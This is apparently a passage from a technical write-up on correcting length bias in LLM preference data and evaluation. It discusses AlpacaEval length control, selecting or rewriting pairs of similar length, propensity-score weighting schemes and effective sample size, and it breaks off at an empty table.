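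Hu and colleagues tested references of similar length on three styles of GPT-4 answer: concise, detailed, and written under a prompt meant to improve quality. On AlpacaEval, win rates from GPT-4's uncorrected verdicts were 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points higher than those from human verdicts. With references of similar length, the difference was about one point for each style. People and GPT-4 therefore seem to agree more when length differs less, although the evidence is limited to three styles from one model.

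Human judges preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time on AdapAlpaca, up from 10.8% on AlpacaEval. The concise answers may still have lost so often because the 200-word intervals are wide. A 40-word answer and a 190-word reference fall into the same interval, even though the reference is almost five times as long. The concise answers may also have been worse. Narrower intervals would help distinguish between these explanations.

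The benchmark also helps estimate how much of DPO's apparent benefit comes from length. For Tülu 2, an earlier family of open models, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and 3.2 on AdapAlpaca. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. If length explains the difference between the benchmarks, it accounts for about a third of the smaller model's gain on AlpacaEval and a sixth of the larger one's. But the difference may not come only from length, because GPT-4 wrote new references for AdapAlpaca, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length may change its meaning or quality.

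### Selection changes the mix of tasks

Pairs of nearly equal length aren't a random sample of all pairs. Some tasks allow little variation in length. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that in a widely used dataset of short summaries, the median chosen response has 32 tokens, the median rejected response has 30, and the longest response has 169. A limit of 100 tokens would remove few of these pairs, but it would remove at least a fifth of the pairs from each of the two main sources for Olmo 3.

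If a dataset has 5,000 pairs of summaries and 5,000 pairs of essays, and a gap filter keeps 98% of the summaries and 30% of the essays, summaries make up 77% of what remains. A researcher who then lists the features that separate chosen from rejected responses will mostly learn what people want from a summary. The list may well differ from the one for the full dataset, and the researcher could easily mistake the whole difference for an effect of removing length bias.

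A filter that keeps only pairs of similar length can also change the data within a single task. The two responses in such a pair may both be refusals, or both follow an instruction to write three sentences. They may also be closer in quality than those in other pairs, which would make annotators' verdicts less consistent. Subsampling and caliper matching have the same problem to a lesser degree. They remove the most pairs from prompts where the longer response wins most often, and those may be the prompts that call for detail.

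A researcher can restore the original mix of prompt types by selecting within each type and then sampling from the remaining pairs in the original proportions. In the invented dataset, this would mean keeping all 1,500 remaining pairs of essays and 1,500 of the 4,900 remaining pairs of summaries, which discards another 3,400 pairs. To help interpret any later comparison of matched with unmatched data, the researcher can also draw a random sample from the full dataset with the same mix of prompt types as the matched data, but without balancing length. If a feature's effect disappears in this sample too, the change in tasks is a better explanation than length.

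### Writing new pairs

Generating new responses avoids discarding prompts. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing responses, either changing the length in a way meant to keep the content or changing the content while keeping the length. They treated two responses as equally long if both fell into the same length bin, using five bins with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens.

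They started with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources and kept those in which the chosen response was longer and the two responses fell into different bins. They also excluded pairs whose responses were at opposite ends of the scale. They then drew 50,000 pairs at random from the remaining 225,000 or so. GPT-4o-mini produced 474,000 rewrites with a new length and 471,000 with new content.

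The researchers first used the rewrites to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a short response B. They replace A with a version of about B's length, or B with a version of about A's length, and score the pair again. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reverse the model's preference, and 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs (47%) met this definition. Most pairs reversed either almost always or almost never, so the exact threshold has little effect on this count.

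For each length-biased pair in which B beat the shortened version of A, the researchers then turned that comparison into a new preference pair for training, with B as the chosen response. They also added pairs in which an original response was chosen over a rewrite of the same length with altered content. This gave about 412,000 new pairs in total.

Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on this data and compared it with ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. The table shows accuracy in percent on parts of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and on Chatbot Arena votes where people preferred the much shorter response. Random guessing scores 50% in every column.

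| Reward model | Chat | Safety | RewardBench average | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.8 | 33.4 | 48.6 | 24.9 |
| Fully retrained on new pairs | 49.1 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Partly retrained on new pairs | 73.2 | 33.2 | 49.7 | 24.8 |
| ODIN | 49.9 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that full retraining reduces length bias without harming general performance. The reduction in bias is well supported, since the original model picked the longer response in three-quarters of the pairs where people preferred the shorter one, and the retrained model no longer does. The claim about general performance is doubtful. The retrained model scores close to 50% in every column, as would a model that had lost its preference for length and learned nothing about quality. Its score on chat also dropped by almost 23 points, which is not visible in the average.

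The results of reinforcement learning look better. Kim and colleagues trained a language model with each reward model except the partly retrained one, and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval. Replacing the original reward model with the retrained one raised the win rate from 28.5% to 32.6% and cut the average answer length by 45%. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Short answers alone can't explain this, since the model trained with ODIN wrote even shorter ones and won only 11.3% of comparisons. However, the ODIN run used different training software and settings, which may have contributed to the difference. It is hard to see how training with a reward model that scores near chance on RewardBench led to better answers. Perhaps the original reward model made answers worse by favoring length, and removing that bias was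 enough to improve them.

The rewrites also probably changed more than length. The permitted methods for changing length include turning prose into bullet points and making an academic tone conversational, and a judge may care about both. In one example, the rewrite added a remark about a singer's "enduring popularity and influence" to a reply about his albums. Shortening is even riskier. The selected pairs could be up to three bins apart, so GPT-4o-mini might have had to cut a response of more than 204 tokens to about 41 or fewer, and most informative answers would lose content if cut by four-fifths.

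The rewrites meant to change content have a different problem. The researchers always labeled the original response as better, even when the rewrite elaborated on it. In the same example, the elaboration added the names of two hit songs, which some readers would consider an improvement.

Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had kept the content, and it removed at most about 1% of them. They had trained the classifier on these same rewrites, labeling every rewrite meant to keep the content as preserving meaning, whether or not GPT-4o-mini had succeeded. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognize which instruction produced a text without learning to detect lost facts.

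The new labels also depend on the rewrites, because people never compared B with the shortened version of A. If shortening removed the point that made A better, B would rightly win, but its win would wrongly count as evidence that A had won through length. Only comparisons that reversed the reward model's preference entered this part of the data, so such mistakes would accumulate there. The follow-up to *JudgmentBench* avoided this weakness by asking lawyers to judge the regenerated outputs. A developer with a smaller budget could ask people to compare a few hundred rewrites with their originals, without telling them which is which, and mark any facts that appear in only one version.

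## Balancing by weighting pairs

Weighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. If the longer response won 75 of the 100 pairs with a certain length gap, a researcher can count each of the other 25 pairs three times, so that both outcomes carry equal total weight. Subsampling would have to discard 50 pairs to reach the same balance.

In real data, few pairs have exactly the same combination of lengths, so the researcher has to estimate how often the longer response wins at each combination, then turn that estimate into weights.

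### The propensity score

Medical researchers have the same problem when the patients who get a treatment are sicker than those who don't. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, define the propensity score as the probability of receiving a treatment, given a person's observed characteristics. For a preference pair, the "treatment" is a win for the longer response, and the characteristics are the two lengths. If the longer response has a tokens and the shorter one has b, the propensity score is

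$$e(a,b) = P(\text{longer response wins} \mid a, b)$$

Pairs of equal length get the weight for e = 0.5.

Rosenbaum and Rubin show that adjusting for e alone removes the bias due to all the observed characteristics. Among pairs with e = 0.75, the longer response wins three-quarters of the time whatever the exact lengths are, so the pairs it won and the pairs it lost have the same mix of lengths. A researcher who also wants to balance prompt type, pair source and judge still has only one number to adjust for. Adjusting for e does not balance characteristics left out of it, such as formatting, except where they vary with length.

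The model for e should use only the variables the researcher wants to balance. If it also takes the responses as input, it will learn to predict the verdict from their quality, and the weights will then remove differences in quality too.

A literature search found no published study that applies propensity weights to length in preference data. The nearest methods correct for length in other ways. Zhang and colleagues combine balanced sampling with a penalty proportional to response length, and Zhao and colleagues model the length bias of the reward model itself. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a way to correct a finished reward model's scores using only a batch of scored responses, without changing the preference data. The evidence for the weights below therefore comes from medicine and survey research. The same mathematics applies, but those studies often balance dozens of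 characteristics across a few thousand people, while preference data may have only two lengths to balance across hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### Weighting pairs or single responses

With pair-level weights, both responses in a pair get the same weight. The loss for training a reward model becomes

$$L_w = -\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

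Each term in the loss contains the difference between two scores, so it needs a single weight. If the pairs in which the longer response wins carry exactly half the weight at every combination of lengths, a reward model that scores length alone can't get its loss below 0.693, which is the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

Pair-level weights also give chosen and rejected responses the same overall length distribution, as long as e depends on both lengths. Among pairs with lengths a and b, the chosen response has length a for half the total weight and length b for the other half, and so does the rejected response. If e depends only on the length gap, the two distributions can still differ, as they can after subsampling on the gap.

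For comparisons of activations, let S be a feature's activity in the longer response minus its activity in the shorter one. The difference between chosen and rejected is S if the longer response won and −S if it lost. When both outcomes have the same total weight, the weighted average difference is

$$\bar D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar S_{\text{won}} - \bar S_{\text{lost}}\big)$$

This is half of an ordinary comparison between a treated and an untreated group, with S as the outcome. Length may affect S strongly, but once the two groups have the same lengths, it affects both averages equally and cancels out.

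To compute response-level weights, the researcher pools all the responses, ignoring how they were paired, and estimates q, the probability that a response of a given length is a chosen one. For example, if q is 0.7 at 400 tokens and 0.4 at 150, a pair with a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 150 gets two inverse-probability weights, 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the chosen response and 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 for the rejected one. After weighting, the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths. These weights can be used to compare averages between the two groups, but not in a pairwise loss, which can't use two weights for one pair.

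This design is simpler because q depends on only one length, but it can mix up length with topic. Suppose half the pairs are recipes with responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the other half are tax questions with responses of 200 and 400, and the longer response always wins. Half of the 200-token responses are chosen and half rejected, but all the chosen ones are recipes and all the rejected ones are about tax, so the features that differ most between them will be about cooking and tax. Comparing within pairs cancels the topic because each prompt contributes one chosen and one rejected response. Pair-level weights are therefore the safer default even for activations, and response-level weights need a q that accounts for the type of prompt.

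### One formula for three sets of weights

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, derive all the common weights from one formula. Let x stand for the two lengths and f(x) for the share of pairs with those lengths. Among pairs that the longer response won, the lengths are distributed in proportion to f(x)e(x), and among those it lost, in proportion to f(x)(1 − e(x)). The researcher picks a function h(x) that sets how much each combination of lengths should count, and uses the weights

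$$w_{\text{won}} = \frac{h(x)}{e(x)}, \qquad w_{\text{lost}} = \frac{h(x)}{1 - e(x)}$$

Multiplying each distribution by its weight gives f(x)h(x) in both cases, so the lengths balance for any h. The choice of h determines which pairs the result describes.

| Weights | h | Longer response won | Longer response lost | Pairs that the result is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | The whole dataset |
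| Matching | min(e, 1 − e) | min(e, 1 − e)/e | min(e, 1 − e)/(1 − e) | Those that one-to-one matching would keep |
| Overlap | e(1 − e) | 1 − e | e | Mostly those whose lengths say little about the winner |

Inverse-probability weights suit questions about the whole dataset, such as which features annotators would favor if length did not affect which response won. They keep the original mix of length gaps, including gaps at which the longer response almost never loses.

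Li and colleagues credit the matching weights to a 2013 paper by Li and Greene, who presented them as a weighting version of pair matching. If the longer response usually wins, each pair it lost gets a weight of 1, and each pair it won gets a weight of (1 − e)/e. In a bin where the longer response won n₊ pairs and lost n₋, subsampling keeps each of the n₊ pairs with probability n₋/n₊, which equals (1 − e)/e when e is the longer response's win rate in that bin. Matching weights therefore give the average result of all possible subsamples without depending on a random seed.

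Error bars for matching weights need some care, because deriving the estimator's large-sample distribution requires some regularity conditions that still need confirming (Orihara, Kawamura and Taguri, 2022, *Comments on 'A weighting analogue to pair matching in propensity score analysis'*). Such conditions often involve smoothness, and min(e, 1 − e) has a corner at e = 0.5, close to where many pairs with small gaps lie. The balance that the weights produce doesn't depend on these conditions.

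With overlap weights, a pair counts in proportion to the probability of the outcome that didn't happen. Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples with equal noise everywhere, these weights give the most precise estimate of any set from the formula. They also argue that the cases with the most weight are worth studying in their own right. In medicine, these are patients for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment, and research on them may be the most useful. The argument is weaker for preference data because nobody starts out wanting to study pairs whose lengths barely predict the winner, although something other than length had to decide those pairs.

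### A worked example

An invented dataset has 1,000 pairs with length gaps of 20, 100 or 300 tokens. The longer response won 690 of the pairs, and chosen responses are 70 tokens longer than rejected ones on average. The longer response won 275 of the 500 pairs with a gap of 20 tokens, so e is 0.55 for that gap. It is 0.75 for a gap of 100 and 0.95 for a gap of 300.

| Length gap | Longer response | Pairs | Inverse-probability weight | Matching weight | Overlap weight |
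|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | Won | 275 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 20 tokens | Lost | 225 | 2.22 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 100 tokens | Won | 225 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 tokens | Lost | 75 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 300 tokens | Won | 190 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300 tokens | Lost | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |

Multiplying each weight by the number of pairs that have it shows whether the two outcomes balance. At a gap of 100 tokens, the matching weights give 225 × 0.333 = 75 for the pairs that the longer response won and 75 × 1 = 75 for the pairs it lost. The next table gives the total weight on each outcome, with the gap's share of all the weight in brackets.

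| Length gap | Inverse-probability | Matching | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 500 (50%) | 225 (73%) | 123.75 (65%) |
| 100 tokens | 300 (30%) | 75 (24%) | 56.25 (30%) |
| 300 tokens | 200 (20%) | 10 (3%) | 9.5 (5%) |

The average length gap is now zero under all three sets of weights, and at every gap, the pairs in which the longer response won carry half the weight. The matching weights add up to 620, the number of pairs that bin subsampling would keep.

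Under inverse-probability weights, the ten pairs in which a response lost despite being 300 tokens longer make up 1% of the pairs but carry 10% of the total weight (200 out of 2,000). They may be the least reliable pairs in the dataset. If annotators clicked the wrong response 3% of the time, about six of the ten would be mistakes, and the weights would amplify them. Under matching and overlap weights, the same ten pairs carry 1.6% and 2.5% of the total, respectively.

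The choice of weights also changes the estimated difference. Suppose that after balancing, chosen responses exceed rejected ones on some feature by 0.1 at the smallest gap, 0.2 at the middle one and 0.6 at the largest. The average difference is then 0.23 with inverse-probability weights, 0.14 with matching weights and 0.15 with overlap weights. All three are correct, but only the first is an average over the original mix of gaps. A researcher who reports one of them should say which weights produced it and, ideally, also report the difference at each gap.

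### Estimating the propensity score

The simplest estimate of e is the longer response's win rate within a bin, as in the example. *Matching Weights are Propensity Score Weights*, a post on statistical methods, treats matching and binning as ways of estimating propensity scores without a formula. (Its title uses "matching weights" for the weights produced by any matching procedure, which is broader than the meaning here.) Binning requires no assumption about how e varies with the two lengths, but it needs a lot of data. Twenty bins for each length give up to 210 combinations, and adding ten types of prompt gives up to 2,100. Many of these will contain too few pairs for a stable win rate.

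Logistic regression avoids empty bins by assuming a shape. The inputs might be the log of each length, the gap, their squares and the type of prompt. Combined with overlap weights, it has a useful property that Li and colleagues prove. The weighted average of every input is exactly the same for the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs it lost, even if the model is wrong. To see why, let Z be 1 if the longer response won and 0 if it lost, and let ê be the estimated score. Fitting by maximum likelihood stops when the sum of x(Z − ê) is zero for every input x, and

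$$\sum_i Z_i(1-\hat e_i)\,x_i \;-\; \sum_i (1-Z_i)\,\hat e_i\,x_i \;=\; \sum_i (Z_i - \hat e_i)\,x_i \;=\; 0$$

The first sum is the total of the input, weighted by the overlap weights, over the pairs that the longer response won. The second is the same total over the pairs it lost. The model's constant is also an input, so the total weights of the two groups are equal too.

Length can remain imbalanced at particular gap sizes even when the average length gap is zero. A logistic regression on the invented dataset, with the gap as its only input, estimates e at 0.555, 0.738 and 0.955, close to the true 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. With overlap weights, the average length gap is zero. With inverse-probability weights from the same regression, chosen responses are about 3 tokens shorter than rejected ones on average, because small errors in the estimates matter more when e is near 1. Under both weightings,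 pairs in which the longer response was chosen have 51.6% of the weight at a gap of 100 tokens and 47% at 300, whereas balance would require 50% at each.

A worse model, such as one that uses the overall win rate of 0.69 for every pair, leaves much more imbalance. The longer response then wins exactly half the total weight, but it wins only 35% of the weight at a gap of 20 tokens and about 90% at 300. Chosen responses are still 37 tokens longer than rejected ones on average. Researchers make this mistake whenever they give more weight to pairs with a shorter winner without regard to the size of the gap.

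More flexible models, such as splines or decision trees, can fit nonlinear relations. Li and colleagues recommend a rich model over a simple one because the aim is to balance the sample at hand, not to learn about the population it came from. They also warn that as a model predicts better, its scores move toward 0 and 1 and precision falls. In the extreme case, a model that memorizes the verdicts gives every pair a score of 0 or 1, so no pairs with different verdicts have similar scores and can be compared.

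Before using the scores, the researcher should check their calibration. Li and colleagues suggest sorting the sample into ten groups by predicted score and comparing the predicted rate with the actual rate in each. If the model predicts that the longer response wins 80% of the time in one group but it wins 70%, the weights for that group will be wrong. To correct this, the researcher can add indicators for the ten groups to the model or switch to a spline.

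After weighting, every measure of imbalance needs another look, this time with the weights:

- the share won by the longer response in each range of length gaps and for each type of prompt
- the standardized mean difference, with the standard deviations still taken from the unweighted data
- the accuracy of a length-only classifier on new prompts

Li and colleagues use an unweighted denominator for a similar measure, because otherwise weights could appear to improve balance just by making the estimate noisier. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes a Python package from Meta that measures the initial imbalance, fits weights, and reports the remaining imbalance and the loss of precision. The package is designed to adjust survey samples to a target population, so it would need some adaptation for preference pairs. Sarig and colleagues also note that such weights don't depend on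 the outcome, so one set can serve many outcomes. A researcher comparing thousands of SAE features would therefore compute the weights only once.

### Balancing without a propensity model

A researcher can also solve for the weights directly, as in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012). The researcher first lists the balance conditions, and a maximum-entropy procedure then finds the weights that meet them while staying as even as possible. The conditions can cover averages, squares and possibly higher powers. For preference pairs, they might require that the pairs the longer response won and the pairs it lost have equal weighted averages of a, b, a², b² and ab.

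This removes the need to model e, and the listed quantities balance exactly whenever a solution exists. But other quantities can remain unbalanced. Two groups can have the same average and spread of lengths and still differ in how many responses exceed 1,000 tokens, and a feature that appears only in very long responses would reflect that difference. Adding conditions on the share of responses in each length range would help.

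Li and colleagues suggest another combination, matching first and then applying overlap weights to the matched sample. This suits length data because chosen responses tend to stay slightly longer after caliper matching, and the weights can remove the remaining difference. In a simulation modeled on a study of 5,735 critically ill patients, matching alone left a bias of 1.44 percentage points, and adding the weights reduced it to 0.81. That simulation balanced 72 characteristics and used a linear model for the outcome, which favors weights that balance averages. The gain would probably be smaller with only two lengths to balance.

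### Where the longer response always wins

All of these methods need overlap, which means that at every combination of lengths, the longer response sometimes wins and sometimes loses. Suppose the longer response had won all 200 pairs with a gap of 300 tokens in the invented dataset. Inverse-probability weights would give each of these pairs a weight of 1, with no pairs won by the shorter response to offset them, so chosen responses would remain 33 tokens longer on average. Matching and overlap weights would be zero for all 200 pairs, so the remaining data would balance but contain no information about gaps of 300 tokens.

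Sarig and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a poll that reaches only people in the United States. Such a poll can't represent Canadians, however much the researcher knows about the respondents.

A smooth model for e can hide a lack of overlap. A logistic regression might put e at 0.98 for the 200 pairs, and none of the weights would look unusual. The researcher should therefore count the wins and losses in each range of lengths before trusting the fitted scores. Ten wins out of ten don't establish a lack of overlap, because a longer response that wins 90% of the time will win all of ten pairs about 35% of the time. After 200 wins out of 200, the true loss rate is unlikely to be above 1.5%.

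Near failures are more common and do more damage under inverse-probability weights. With intended quality as the label, the longer output loses only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. If a researcher treated e as constant, each of those 11 would get a weight of about 139, and together they would make up half the total weight.

Li and colleagues compared medical spending between 10,130 White and 1,522 Asian respondents in a US survey, using weights meant to make the two groups similar in health and demographics. Under inverse-probability weights, one Asian woman with a very high body mass index received almost a third of her group's total weight, and the groups differed more on several characteristics than they had before weighting. Under overlap weights, no Asian respondent received more than 0.08% of the group's weight. The estimated difference in yearly spending was $2,458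 with inverse-probability weights and $1,302 with overlap weights. Some of this gap is expected because the two estimates describe different mixes of people, but the inverse-probability estimate also depends heavily on one person.

A common remedy is to cap extreme propensity scores or discard the units that have them, but the result can then depend on the cutoff. In the same survey, the inverse-probability estimate for White and Hispanic respondents was $512 with no cutoff, $1,012 with scores capped at 0.05 and 0.95, and $1,347 with scores capped at 0.1 and 0.9. Overlap weights need no cutoff because they shrink smoothly to zero in the cells where one outcome is missing.

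### Regression across missing lengths

Regression adjustment fits a curve to the lengths in the data and uses it to make predictions for lengths the data may not include. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which produced the corrected scores that Hu and colleagues questioned.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit the judge model's verdicts with a logistic regression. For a fixed baseline model, which supplies the reference answers, it is

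$$P(\text{tested model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \varphi \tanh\big(\Delta / s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is the tested model's general advantage, Δ is the length of its answer minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of Δ, and φ is the effect of length. The last term allows for prompts that are harder or easier for the baseline. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional character matters less than the one before. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all the prompts with Δ set to zero. This method treats length as an undesirable mediator, so the corrected score is meant to capture only the part of a model's advantage that doesn't pass through length.

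The correction makes the benchmark harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That improvement is promising but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

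They also tested an alternative that works like inverse-probability weighting with two bins. It averages the win rate on prompts where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, but truncating answers could inflate the score. When the researchers cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only some good ones of about the baseline's length, the score rose by 40.8 points. A few intact answers could make up half the score, much as a few rare pairs can dominate a weighted dataset. The regression score rose by only 8.5 points, partly because a penalty keeps φ small.

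Regression is steadier here because it uses information from other lengths through the assumed curve. When there are no answers near the baseline's length, the corrected score depends on that curve alone. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap in length, and that if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length.

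Judging from the formula, the correction would work poorly when a model's answers are all much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are 1,500 to 2,500 characters longer, with a standard deviation of 300. Then Δ/s is at least 5 for every answer, tanh is practically 1, and the length term is just φ. The data determine the sum θ + φ but not how to divide it. Because of the penalty on φ, the regression assigns most of the sum to θ. If the judge favored these answers for their length, the corrected score would count most of that bias as quality.

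D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened to one of their own models, which they had trained to imitate a stronger model's responses. Its corrected win rate rose by 6.99 points, while its best gain on one set of questions from MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, was 2.45 points. Its responses also became 1,883 characters longer on average. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The model's best gain on another set of MixEval-Hard questions was 5.05 points, and an average increase in length doesn't show how many answers were still close to the baseline's length. Extrapolation may have caused errors, but extra length did not reliably raise the corrected win rate. Two other models in the study gave responses that were 6,108 and 12,669 characters longer, and their corrected win rates fell by 0.47 and 22.29 points.

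In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) compare a model that follows a written specification with one trained by DPO, and correct the win rates with a simpler regression whose only input is the difference in length. They report that the correction shifts each win rate by at most 6 points, although one comparison in their results moves by 9, from 61% to 70%. On two datasets, the model following the specification wrote much longer answers, yet its win rates over DPO were still 83% and 82% after correction. They conclude that length did not drive those wins. That follows only if enough of the answers were close in length, and they don't describe checking this. If nearly all the specification model's answers were longer, the corrected win rate would come from extending a straight line fitted to about 100 comparisons, hardly any of which were between answers of similar length.

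A plot of the length differences would show whether such a correction interpolates or extrapolates. If it extrapolates, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the models for shorter or longer answers to fill in the missing lengths. For preference data, the equivalent is to write new responses at those lengths and have people judge them.

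## Effective sample size and the cost of weighting

Unequal weights make averages less precise. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision. If 1,000 weighted pairs have an ESS of 500, their average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 500 pairs.

### Kish's formula

Let yᵢ be whatever the researcher measures on pair i, such as an SAE feature's activity in the chosen response minus its activity in the rejected one. The weighted average is

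$$\bar y_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose that the measurements are uncorrelated, that they all have the same variance σ², and that the weights are fixed numbers. Multiplying a measurement by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add up. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_w) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

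A plain average of m pairs has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in the 1960s:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For example, four pairs with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an ESS of 6²/12 = 3. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) interprets the formula in terms of probability. If someone draws two pairs with replacement, with probability proportional to their weights, the chance of drawing the same pair twice is 1/ESS.

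Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ESS, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out, so it doesn't matter whether they add up to 1 or to the number of pairs. The same paper proves that, for characteristics with finitely many values, the ratio of ESS to sample size approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. A researcher with 200,000 pairs can therefore use a few thousand of them to estimate how much weighting the full set would reduce the ESS.

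Survey researchers often report the design effect, which is the number of pairs divided by the ESS. *weightflow* (2026), which describes an R package for survey weights, gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$\text{design effect} = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = 1 + CV^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The two forms are equal because the average squared weight is the square of the mean weight plus the variance of the weights. With equal weights, CV is zero and the design effect is 1.

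The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. In a simulated survey of 1,000 people, Sarig and colleagues report a design effect of 1.90 and an effective sample size of 527. Weighting should therefore have made the confidence interval 38% wider, and it actually made it 36% wider.

A design effect of 1.96 means a project needs 1.96 times as many pairs to match the precision of an unweighted sample. Calculating the design effect normally requires the weights, which a researcher doesn't have before collecting the data. For medical studies, *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) offers an approximation that needs only two summary numbers.

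### How much one bin keeps

Suppose a bin contains n pairs with similar lengths and the longer response won a share e of them. Inverse-probability, matching and overlap weights all give the pairs it won a weight proportional to 1/e and the pairs it lost a weight proportional to 1/(1 − e). The weights add up to n + n = 2n, and their squares add up to

$$\frac{n}{e} + \frac{n}{1-e} = \frac{n}{e(1-e)}$$

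Dividing (2n)² by this sum gives an ESS of 4e(1 − e)n, so the bin keeps a fraction 4e(1 − e) of its original sample size. The next table applies this formula to the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the discussion of weights and compares the result with bin subsampling.

| Length gap | Pairs | e | Share kept by weighting | ESS with weighting | Pairs left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
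| 20 tokens | 500 | 0.55 | 99% | 495 | 450 |
| 100 tokens | 300 | 0.75 | 75% | 225 | 150 |
| 300 tokens | 200 | 0.95 | 19% | 38 | 20 |

Balancing barely reduces the effective sample size when the longer response wins slightly more than half the time, but reduces it greatly when one outcome is rare.

Weighting keeps a larger effective sample size than subsampling in every bin because it uses the pairs that subsampling discards. At a gap of 300 tokens, the longer response won 190 pairs and lost 10. Subsampling compares the 10 losses with 10 randomly chosen wins, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of σ²(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.20σ². Weighting compares the 10 losses with all 190 wins, which reduces the variance to σ²(1/10 + 1/190) ≈ 0.105σ². More wins could not reduce it below the 0.10σ² that comes from the 10 losses, so weighting always keeps less than twice the effective sample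 size that subsampling does.

### Comparing the sets of weights

Over the whole dataset, the ESS also depends on how much weight each bin gets.

| Method | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | ESS | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weights | 2,000 | 7,831 | 511 | 1.96 |
| Matching weights | 620 | 520 | 740 | 1.35 |
| Overlap weights | 379 | 189.5 | 758 | 1.32 |
| Bin subsampling | 620 | 620 | 620 | 1.61 |

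The fairest comparison is between matching weights and subsampling, because both produce the same mix of length gaps and so estimate the same quantity. Weighting has an effective sample size of 740, compared with 620 for subsampling, so its standard error is about 8% smaller.

The inverse-probability weights do worst because they keep the original mix of gaps. If s_b is a bin's share of the total weight and ESS_b is the effective sample size within that bin, then

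$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}} = \sum_b \frac{s_b^2}{\mathrm{ESS}_b}$$

The pairs with a gap of 300 tokens have 20% of the inverse-probability weight but an ESS of only 38, so they contribute 54% of the variance. Overlap weights give each bin a share proportional to its own ESS. The total ESS is then the sum over the bins, 495 + 225 + 38 = 758, which is the highest possible for any weights that balance every bin.

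Their higher ESS does not justify using overlap weights when a researcher wants an average over the whole dataset. In the earlier example, a feature's advantage in chosen responses grew with the length gap. Its average was 0.23 under inverse-probability weights and 0.15 under overlap weights. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the standard errors are 0.044 and 0.036, respectively. Switching to overlap weights would reduce the standard error by 0.008 but move the estimate about 0.08 away from the average the researcher wanted.

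Overlap weights give the most precise answer when a researcher only wants to know whether a feature differs at equal length and has no particular mix of length gaps in mind. If the question is about the whole dataset and the effective sample size is too low, the researcher needs more pairs in which a much longer response lost.

### Capping the weights

Researchers often cap large weights to raise the ESS. In the invented dataset, a cap of 10 affects only the ten pairs in which the longer response lost despite a gap of 300 tokens. Their weights drop from 20 to 10 each, and the ESS rises from 511 to 747. But the pairs the longer response won at that gap still have a total weight of 200, and the pairs it lost now have only 100. Lower caps raise the ESS further but increase this kind of imbalance.

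| Cap on inverse-probability weights | ESS | Weight on longer winners to longer losers at 300 tokens | Average length gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
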